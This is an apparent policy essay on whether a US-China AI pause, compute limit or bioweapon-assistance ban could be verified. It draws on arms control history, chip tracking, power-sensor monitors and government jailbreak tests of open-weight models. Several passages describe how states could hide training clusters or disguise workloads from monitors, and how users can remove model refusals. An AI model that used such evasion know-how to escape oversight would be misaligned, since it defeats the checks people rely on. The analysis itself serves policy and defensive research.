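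At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), from Russian state media. Their statement does not replace the limits in the expired US-Russian nuclear pact. NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* quotes Pavel Podvig, a researcher at a United Nations institute, who thinks the real loss is transparency. Another expert it quotes fears that each country will add hundreds of warheads because it assumes the other is doing so.

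### The worldwide phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful worldwide phase-out of a technology. It obliges 197 parties to stop producing chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gives poorer countries money to switch to substitutes, and restricts trade with countries that stay outside. Finke notes that no party has withdrawn. Governments first agreed to a convention in 1985 that mainly committed them to research, then added binding limits two years later. AI negotiators could follow the same order.

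China agreed to end production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that worldwide emissions had been rising since about 2012, although countries were declaring almost no production. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency then found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using the gas, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced much of the worldwide increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan and calculated where the wind had carried the gas from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the worldwide increase, and most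 of it came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, below their 2008–2012 level, according to measurements from the same two stations that Park and colleagues reported in 2021.

An authoritarian government corrected a violation after foreigners proved it. But no public evidence suggests that Chinese leaders ordered the production, and they gained no strategic advantage from it. Stopping some foam factories was much easier than giving up a military advantage would be. Foreign scientists could also measure the gas without China's permission, whereas a secret training run releases nothing that reveals what the chips are computing. The case is good evidence that Beijing can enforce rules on its companies when it wants to, but weaker evidence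 about what it would do with a secret project of its own.

### China's nuclear record

China denounced the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in the 1960s but joined it in 1992. The treaty forbids most members to acquire nuclear weapons and lets five countries, including China, keep theirs. China therefore gave up little by joining, and its membership helped to keep its neighbours from building weapons.

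China also signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, shortly after its last announced test. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, but both say they have stopped testing. The State Department has concerns about whether China and Russia are keeping their promises not to test, because the two countries reveal so little about what happens at their test sites.

China has always refused numerical limits on its arsenal. In February 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesman, quoted by NDTV, said it was "neither fair nor reasonable" to ask China to join disarmament talks at this stage because its forces were far below the American level. Fox News reports estimates of about 4,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia, and a projection of about 1,000 for China by 2030. In 2020 a senior Chinese official said China would gladly join the talks if the United States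 first cut its arsenal to China's level.

China's arms control record is the most important precedent for negotiating a limit on the pace of AI development, or a halt, with Beijing. China has accepted rules that applied to other countries or required little of it, but it has refused to negotiate limits on its own nuclear arsenal while it trails the United States and Russia. Trump's experience with New START suggests that demanding China's participation may produce no agreement.

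An equal ceiling could look fair to Beijing much sooner in AI than in nuclear weapons, because China is years behind the United States in warheads but only months behind in AI. But a ceiling that froze the American lead would repeat the inequality that China already rejects in nuclear arms control.

### Whether regime type matters

Closed states are better at keeping secrets. Soviet journalists could not investigate Sverdlovsk in 1979, but two published articles calling for an inquiry in 1990, after Mikhail Gorbachev had loosened censorship. According to the State Department, Russia now treats any disclosure about the Soviet programme as a crime. Defectors did reveal much of what the West learned about Biopreparat, but given this secrecy, an AI agreement with China should not rely heavily on whistleblowers.

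Democracies have a different weakness, since a new leader may abandon what an earlier one signed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The Soviet Union violated it by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites spotted in 1983. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. The treaty survived until 2002, when President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it. Finke recalls that Bush wanted defences against terrorists and smaller hostile states.

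The United States also left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, in 2018 under Trump, although international inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The agreement capped Iran's uranium enrichment and lengthened the time it would need to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Chinese negotiators can point to this case when Americans ask whether China would keep its word.

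Catching a government that cheats in secret requires inspectors. When a government withdraws openly, a longer notice period gives the other side more time to prepare. New START and the NPT require three months' notice, while the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which slowed warship construction, required two years. Japan gave notice in 1934, so its rivals had two years to prepare for the end of the limits. But even two years' notice of leaving an AI halt would be useful only if inspectors stayed until the notice period ended.

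Statistical studies disagree on whether democracies are more reliable allies than other states. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds found that democracies were less likely to break their promises to allies once a war began. A year later, Gartzke and Gleditsch argued in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid. Both articles concern promises that governments make and then keep or break in public, so they offer little guidance on whether a government would violate an AI pause by running a secret data centre.

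Leeds also found that states were more likely to break a promise if their power or political institutions had changed since they made it. This finding may be more useful to AI negotiators than a comparison of regimes, since AI itself could change the balance of power during the agreement. That risk is another reason for short terms and regular renegotiation.

Authoritarian states also differ greatly in how well they comply with arms control treaties. North Korea was already violating the NPT when it announced its withdrawal in 2003, according to the State Department, and Syria secretly built a reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. But most authoritarian members have never tried to build a bomb. Each government's goals, and what it expected to happen if it was caught cheating, explain these differences better than its type of regime.

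### What AI shares with these cases

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. They commonly justify the comparison by pointing out that both technologies have peaceful and military uses, matter greatly to national power and could cause harm on a global scale. The other precedents resemble AI in different ways:

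| Precedent | What AI has in common with it | Where AI differs |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Legitimate research can hide forbidden work | Frontier training needs far more equipment than a germ laboratory |
| Chemical weapons | Private companies make products with civilian and military uses | Anyone can copy a finished model at almost no cost |
| Missiles and warheads | Two countries hold most of what matters | A missile has one main purpose, while a chip can run almost any program |
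| Uranium and plutonium | A few suppliers control an essential input | Chips are not radioactive, so detectors cannot find them |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Companies have a commercial motive to cheat | Substitutes existed, and outsiders could measure violations in the air |

A halt is harder to win support for than most of these treaties were, because AI has civilian as well as military uses. Giving up medium-range missiles took nothing from the civilian economy, while a ban on large training runs would also mean giving up future medicines and software. A narrow ban on specific uses of AI avoids most of these losses.

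The speed of AI progress is a more serious difference. A missile limit written in 1987 still described the forbidden weapons accurately thirty years later, but a FLOP threshold may need revision every year. The Montreal Protocol is a partial solution, because its parties can tighten the schedule for chemicals already on its list without negotiating a new treaty.

Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start. International agreements can still regulate private industry, as the chemical convention and the Montreal Protocol do. Companies may be worse than armies at keeping secrets. Hatz cites work by the philosopher Toby Ord showing that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Such leaks would help a government discover a rival's secret AI project, but would also help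 other countries copy it.

Fear of AI is weaker than fear of nuclear weapons was. Everyone could see what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, while governments and experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, think the NPT became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They see no similar shared understanding about AI yet.

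These cases are a biased sample because they include only negotiations that succeeded. Coe and Vaynman's finding that arms control is rare suggests that many possible agreements were never made. The treaties that do exist may also have attracted states that planned to comply anyway. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this self-selection and still found that NPT members were substantially less likely to seek nuclear weapons. That is encouraging for an agreement to stop additional countries from building frontier AI. It does not show that the countries leading in AI would stop, because the NPT let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their arsenals.

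Harack and colleagues describe a pessimistic reading of history in which no treaty has ever significantly restrained a strategically important military technology that had no substitute. States gave up biological and chemical weapons while they or their allies had nuclear ones, and Cold War treaties only partly limited nuclear arsenals. Harack and colleagues prefer a more balanced reading, in which new technologies have sometimes led governments to consider arrangements they would otherwise have thought impossible.

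The closest precedent for a halt between the leading countries is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented in 1946. An international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have given up its bombs. The Soviet Union, then three years from its own first nuclear test, rejected the plan because, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, it thought the Americans were trying to make their lead permanent.

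## Engineering studies of checking limits on compute

To check a pace limit or a halt, inspectors would have to account for nearly all the world's AI chips and find out what the declared ones are computing.

### What the main studies conclude

In their Oxford study of July 2025, Harack and colleagues deliberately chose difficult conditions. They assumed that developers could train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms would quickly increase what a given amount of compute could do. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, which a treaty might have to regulate too. A method that works under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions.

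Harack and colleagues found that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, although some would need large investments in equipment. Rules on what data centres compute, including a pace limit or a halt, could not be verified when the study appeared but could become verifiable within a few years of serious effort. The researchers are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, because armies are very unlikely to accept the checks. They also found that research and policy work done now would make later agreements cheaper and less risky to verify.

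A scheme for detecting AI emergencies inside data centres is rated only a "maybe", even after five years of work. A channel for reporting AI incidents would therefore depend on honest reports for some time.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a government that spends billions of dollars on cheating. They want checks that would make a forbidden training run take at least a hundred times as long. Most of the methods they survey need years of development, but they argue that giving inspectors more access can often replace technology. For example, an inspector who is allowed to read the code on a chip does not need a device that proves what the code does.

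Both studies conclude that verification is feasible if governments want it enough, but they are not independent, because Aaron Scher is an author of both. He also led the work on MIRI's draft treaty. The studies' ratings are expert judgements, in many cases about equipment that nobody had built.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. The layers include chip security features, network monitoring and interviews. The researchers want each layer to work even if the others fail. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until engineers have made substantial progress.

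The readiness estimates in the table come mostly from Scher and Thiergart, who assume that someone pays for the work and that the inspected state cooperates where its cooperation is needed.

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | Security cost to the inspected state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips that go missing | Under a year | Rivals learn how much compute it is buying |
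| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared sites | Satellites in use; power records need access | Power records also reveal industrial activity |
| Inspections and cameras | Chips removed, added or altered at declared sites | Under two years | Inspectors see the inside of sensitive buildings |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Changes that would let many chips train together | Under a year | Low, since nobody reads the code |
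| Power sensors | Work that differs from what the owner declared | Under two years | Brief access to code; signals may reveal a model's design |
| Re-running samples of work | False records of training | One to five years | Code, data and parameters enter a shared facility |
| Network monitoring | Data traffic that declared work does not explain | Designs and pilots | Low if the monitor passes on only coded fingerprints |
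| Secure hardware | Forbidden operations, which it might also block | Two to five years | A hidden flaw could let a rival spy or interfere |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites and projects that staff know about | Ready | Staff may reveal unrelated secrets |
| National technical means | Any of the above, unreliably | In use | The state cannot control what its rival learns |

### Following chips from the factory

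Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. Other steps in production are even more concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the packaging of these chips, three companies make their high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the necessary lithography machines. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and testing to a declared data centre. There they would check the identity of a random sample of chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed.

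For now, a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to hide. But China would have to admit monitors to its own chip plants too, which would show rivals how far Chinese manufacturing had advanced.

Chips could also report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time its response, which shows the farthest the chip could be from each server. This would spare governments many inspections. But each chip needs a secret key to prove its identity, and a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough.

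Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch had matched only about 15 per cent to specific buildings, though it was looking only for very large sites. Governments with access to sales records would do much better, but even if they accounted for 98.5 per cent of chips, as the AI Futures Project assumes in Plan A, about 300,000 would still be missing.

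### Finding hidden sites

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat. It needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it has the kind of cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. An analyst can notice this mismatch in satellite images. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a recognition program found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

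The cooling units of a cluster with 1,000 H100-equivalents look like those of a hospital or supermarket. With 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records also become less useful as clusters get smaller. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to a power company, although it could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Millions of ordinary businesses each use as much electricity as a small cluster.

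These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that tried could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult. This pessimism goes against their interest, because they work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that wants an AI treaty. But their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

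They expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous models need fewer chips. Inspectors can keep watching declared chips even in small clusters, but they have to find an undeclared cluster before they can watch it.

### Why the size of a hidden cluster matters

Take a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds of work by one chip, and more chips divide that time between them. Sixteen chips need about five years, while 10,000 need about three days. (MIRI's treaty assumes a faster, less precise number format, with which 16 chips would need about two years.)

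At the rate cited with MIRI's treaty, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take a ninth of that in two years and one eighty-first in four.

| Hidden H100s | Prospect of finding them | Time to train the model today | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Very poor | 5 years | 7 months | 3 weeks |
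| 100 | Poor; they fit in a container | 10 months | 1 month | 4 days |
| 1,000 | Uncertain | 1 month | 3 days | 9 hours |
| 10,000 | Good, unless the owner disguises the site | 3 days | 8 hours | 1 hour |

A group that could keep its training run secret for six months would need about 160 H100s to train this model today, about 53 after one year, 18 after two and 6 after three. An undeclared cluster of 16 chips, the most that MIRI's treaty allows, would therefore become dangerous by this measure in a little over two years. To keep the original margin of safety, the parties would have to cut the limit on undeclared clusters to five chips after one year and to a single chip after two, when it would cover ordinary office equipment.

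Faster chips and better ways of linking distant computers make the problem worse. If developers learned to train efficiently over slow connections, a hundred containers with 100 chips each could work together as one cluster of 10,000. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rely much more on tracking chips than on searching for buildings, and they think inspectors may have to monitor sites with only a few hundred chips.

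Checking is far easier if the ceiling is higher. Other proposals forbid only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s about eight years, so inspectors could concentrate on sites that satellites can see. But a high ceiling permits much more capable models, and algorithmic progress also makes it less effective over time. After four years of algorithmic progress at the same rate, those 10,000 chips could train an equally capable model in about five weeks. A few years of reliable checking is valuable if the parties use the time to improve their methods, but neither ceiling can stay fixed for a decade unless the agreement also limits research, as MIRI's draft does.

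### Switching chips off or slowing their connections

The surest way to show that a data centre isn't training a model is to cut its power. Inspectors could confirm this with a meter without learning anything about the owner's software. But a shutdown would stop every service the data centre provides, so governments would probably accept it only in an emergency or for a few weeks while they set up other checks.

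Slow connections would be less disruptive. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters, whereas a model that answers questions mostly sends and receives short pieces of text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between them. The groups could still run models for customers, but could not easily work together on a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables and cameras without reading any code.

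This is one of the most promising measures for an early halt because it uses existing equipment. But it would not enforce a low ceiling on training compute. At the speed assumed above, a single group of 128 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, though a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take it about 600 years. The slow links might also prevent some legitimate work with images and video, and new training methods that exchange less data could make the measure ineffective.

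### Reading a chip's power supply

Sensors on a chip's power supply might reveal training without giving inspectors permanent access to the software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that programs have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested them against owners trying to disguise their work.

Researchers have since begun to run such tests, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two from 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training from a chip's electric current with 97 per cent accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent with readings from nine types of chip. Both methods learned from examples of forbidden training, and both did worse against some disguises not among them, with detection falling to 43 per cent in one case.

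Kimpson tried the reverse approach on an Nvidia H200 chip hosted by Amodo. He recorded the current while the chip did permitted work or stood idle, and had a program flag anything that looked different. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second periods of training, including training he had disguised in five ways. When he hid 188 short episodes of training among ordinary inference, it detected all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

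The result is impressive, but Kimpson tested a single chip running a very small model. If each chip in a data centre of 10,000 had a monitor that performed equally well, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They could reduce that number by reacting only when many monitors raised the alarm together, as should happen during a large training run. Kimpson also found that the monitor can fail without warning if the owner corrupts the original recording of permitted work. He did not test the monitor against an opponent who kept adjusting the disguise to defeat it.

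Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia A100 chips and calculated the most hidden computation that could escape notice. With a power meter alone, the worst case was 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity, so the meter ruled out almost nothing. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose several other restrictions, the figure fell to about 6 per cent.

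Six per cent of a large data centre is still a lot of compute. If the result held for 10,000 H100s, about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second would be unexplained. That is enough to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three weeks, though a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about fifty years. The 6 per cent is an upper limit, and a real cheater might achieve much less, but power sensors alone can't enforce a low compute ceiling in large data centres.

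### Re-running work and monitoring the network

A pace limit requires more detail than a halt, because inspectors have to know how large each permitted run was. The chips' owner could keep a full record of the run, including the code, the data and copies of the model at many stages. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen short sections on other chips and see whether they got the same result. They would then compare the total work they had confirmed with what the owner's chips could have done in that time. If the unaccounted capacity was too small for a forbidden run, the owner would have complied.

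Estimates of training compute are inexact because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart note that a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP might therefore involve 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors have to allow for the difference, and a cheater could try to use that allowance for undeclared computation.

However, random checks can be efficient, because the number needed does not grow with the size of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of catching at least one false record as 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the share of records that are false and *k* is the number checked. If one record in a thousand is false, inspectors who make 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of catching one.

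Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device to stop owners from rewriting those records. It sits on the cables into and out of a data centre and gives inspectors a short coded fingerprint of everything that passes. Inspectors can't reconstruct the data from the fingerprint, but they can use it to check whether the owner has changed any record they later ask for. A simple optical splitter lets the owner watch the same signal and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other has made.

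The device is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The device is meant to make it very hard to send the results of secret work out of the building over the network. It would not directly detect the work or stop somebody from carrying the results out by hand, so the site would also need guards and cameras.

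Re-running is also difficult because it requires access to the code and the model, which developers most want to protect. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. It would run agreed tests on each side's secrets and release only the results. They suggest starting with privacy features that some leading chips already have, or with network devices like the one Cankaya and colleagues describe. Nobody has yet shown that such a centre could resist both Chinese and American intelligence.

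Amodo is building a pilot that combines network monitoring with re-running on a rack of H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing has equipped racks of H100 servers for tests in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. According to Amodo, that team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Its independence is valuable because most reports in this field come from people who hope the technology will work.

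### Building the checks into hardware

Chips could eventually be built to record or restrict the computations they run. A chip might, for example, run only while it had a valid licence from an international body. Harack and colleagues are cautious about adding such features, because nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and Beijing would have good reason to suspect a secret function in an American design. Even after engineers had agreed on a design, replacing enough of the old chips would take several years.

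A quicker option is to put a simpler security processor next to an existing chip, inside a sealed case that would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. Both countries could inspect this processor more easily, or make it together in an older factory. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version for tracking location would take one or two years to develop and about another year to produce and install. A version that could judge what the chip was computing would take longer to develop.

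### Asking people

Some of the most useful checks need no new equipment. Inspectors could interview engineers separately and compare their accounts, and governments could offer money and protection to people who report secret projects. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but the programmes' value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret project with 10,000 chips involves builders, electricians and suppliers as well as researchers, while a cluster of 100 might involve only a few carefully chosen staff. Interviews and informants therefore become less useful as clusters get smaller, at about the same size as satellites do.

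A breakout from an AI halt might need to be stopped within months, and informants may be too slow for that, as they were with the Soviet biological weapons programme. In China, the personal risk would probably deter most informants.

National technical means include satellite pictures, but intelligence agencies can also intercept messages, break into networks and recruit insiders. These methods are particularly important for finding undeclared sites, which inspectors have no right to enter. But the evidence may be hard to show other governments without exposing how the agency got it. Harack and colleagues do not expect espionage to provide reliable, continuous knowledge of everything a rival's data centres compute.

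### Whether to wait for better tools

Governments could begin with human inspectors now or wait for devices that protect their secrets. Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in the AI Frontiers article *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that no new technology is necessary. Under their plan, Whole-Lab Inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question employees, enter data centres, and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of compute use.

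Most AI companies already keep these records for their own purposes, so Choussat and Khoja think the companies could easily share them. AI agents would help the inspectors search the huge volume of material. With this much access, inspectors could check rules that they couldn't check with power sensors, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research without supervision or on which abilities a developer may improve. To find projects outside the declared companies, the governments would compare the chipmakers' sales records with the chips they had seen.

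Opponents doubt that either government would admit such inspectors. They think that states will accept monitoring only if it protects trade secrets and military information, and that the devices that could provide this protection are not yet secure against a determined government. On this view, an international slowdown may have to wait for years of research.

Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies are already so easy to spy on that inspectors would reveal little more. This is the weakest part of their case, because ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are still six to seven months behind, and they probably would not be if they already had full access to American secrets. Whole-Lab Inspection would give them much better access, and the faster spread of knowledge would also leave less time to respond during a pause. The United States would give away more technical knowledge than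 China because it is ahead, while the Chinese government would have to let foreigners read private messages inside its most important companies.

They also compare their plan with the work of inspectors who counted nuclear warheads in Russia and the United States. The comparison suits inspectors who count chips far better than those who read a company's research, because the warhead inspectors could do their job without learning how to build a warhead, while an inspector who reads AI code learns much of what a competitor would need.

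Choussat and Khoja are right that inspectors could start work without waiting for perfect devices, and their plan may be the only way to check detailed research rules in the next year or two. But they treat political will as separate from the inspection method, when a government's willingness to sign depends partly on what it would have to reveal. They are also confident that Whole-Lab Inspection would catch cheating, though nobody has tried it between rival states.

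How long the parties should wait depends on what they want to limit. For a short halt with a high ceiling on compute, they could count chips, slow the links between them and post inspectors at the doors, all without exposing a model's code. A pace limit would let secret and valuable research continue, so inspectors would need to know much more about that research. Unless both governments accept inspectors with access to the whole lab, checking a pace limit will probably require a reliable way to re-run work in a facility that neither side controls.

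## Tests of whether dangerous assistance can be banned

Governments that wanted to keep AI out of biological weapons could make three quite different promises, and inspectors could check some far better than others. Many people expect a ban on one dangerous use of AI to be the easiest restriction to agree on, because it would leave developers free to train models of any size, and inspectors would therefore not need to trace chips or re-run training.

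| Promise | What an inspector could observe | What the inspector would miss |
|---|---|---|
| State-use ban: governments do not use AI to develop biological weapons | Very little without entering laboratories | A few scientists using an existing model on a disconnected machine |
| Refusal rule: developers must make their models refuse to help with such weapons | How a model answers test questions | Copies that users have altered, and models that nobody outside the company can reach |
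| Release ban: developers may not release models able to give such help | Whether the public can use or download a model | Copies already in circulation, and abilities that the tests failed to find |

The refusal rule and the release ban protect mainly against criminals and terrorists, while the state-use ban binds governments. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) similarly divides the risks from Chinese AI into direct use by the Chinese state and the worldwide spread of Chinese systems, partly through open-weight models.

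### How much AI helps a novice

The best public evidence on the biological danger is a laboratory trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the rest had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous answers), so the trial measured what the models could do, including help that would normally be blocked.

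Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. Even if ten people with AI had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. People with AI got further through most of the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would be a hindrance, to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

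AI helps much more with biology problems that people can solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on such problems as novices with only the internet. Although the models had safeguards, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could have dangerous uses.

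The two results are compatible, because a model can explain a procedure to someone who still lacks the skill to carry it out. But a release ban depends on whether a model is "able to help", and a treaty body would reach opposite answers depending on which result it used. Computer tests probably overstate the danger from novices. Laboratory trials are more realistic but slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it the following February, when developers had already released stronger models. Neither study shows how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills.

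The low completion rate is therefore a weak reason to dismiss a ban. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, expects models to reach a harmful level of biological ability soon.

If laboratory work remains the main obstacle for attackers, governments could also control that work. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND thinks no single safeguard is enough and recommends combining limits on access to AI with measures such as screening for the materials an attacker would need. An inspector could examine a supplier's screening records much more easily than a scientist's conversations with a model.

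### What models do when testers ask

A refusal rule is the simplest of the three promises to start testing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran such a test on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how staff downloaded the model, ran it on their own servers and asked it for 30 kinds of openly malicious help with cyberattacks. They then repeated the requests with publicly known jailbreaks, prompts intended to overcome a refusal.

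GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved developing working attacks on software flaws. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not assess whether these answers were correct.

The American models had an advantage in this comparison because they ran with the extra filters their developers add to public services. GLM-5.2 ran without such filters, as it would for anyone who downloaded it. The test is therefore a fair guide to what help a user can get, but a poorer guide to how carefully each company trained its model. CAISI is also part of the US government, which would be a party to an agreement, and its biological questions are secret, so Beijing cannot check the result.

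Earlier Chinese models had done worse in tests. In 2025 NIST, the agency that CAISI belongs to, found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The GLM-5.2 test used different questions, so comparing the two results gives only a rough measure of progress. Concordia AI, an organisation outside the US government, has also seen improvement. It runs a monitoring platform in China that compares 15 developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, on cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, as *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* says its report for early 2026 showed better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control.

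Beijing can also get its companies to make their models refuse questions on subjects it cares about. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* describes a 2026 study that put 145 politically sensitive questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused 30 to 60 per cent of the time, and the Western models at most 3 per cent. Refusals about pathogens would be harder to get right, because a vaccine researcher may ask many of the same questions as an attacker.

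The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades for safety practices to one American company (xAI), one Chinese (DeepSeek) and one European (Mistral). Chinese developers publish little that a foreign government could use to judge their models. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 releases by nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of them. Only nine of those had results available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

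A treaty would also need larger tests than these. A model that answers one dangerous request in twenty would pass a test of 30 independent questions about one time in five. Testers would need about 300 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a model that answers one dangerous request in a hundred.

### When users can remove the refusal

CAISI warns that people who run their own copy of an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks. A refusal rule can therefore work for models that people use through a company's service, but not for models they download. To stop open-weight models from giving dangerous assistance, the parties would have to prevent the release of those able to give it.

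Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, likewise sees the popularity of Chinese open-weight models as exposing the limits of safeguards that developers control. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had already used DeepSeek's model in cyberattacks against organisations in 14 countries.

A release ban would hurt Chinese companies much more than American ones, which keep the parameters of their best models secret. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that Chinese developers have given up revenue by publishing their models but gained users worldwide, brand recognition and trust. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes open-weight release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, supported by state policy and capital.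 The committee is hostile to China, but the commercial benefits alone would give Chinese companies good reason to oppose a ban.

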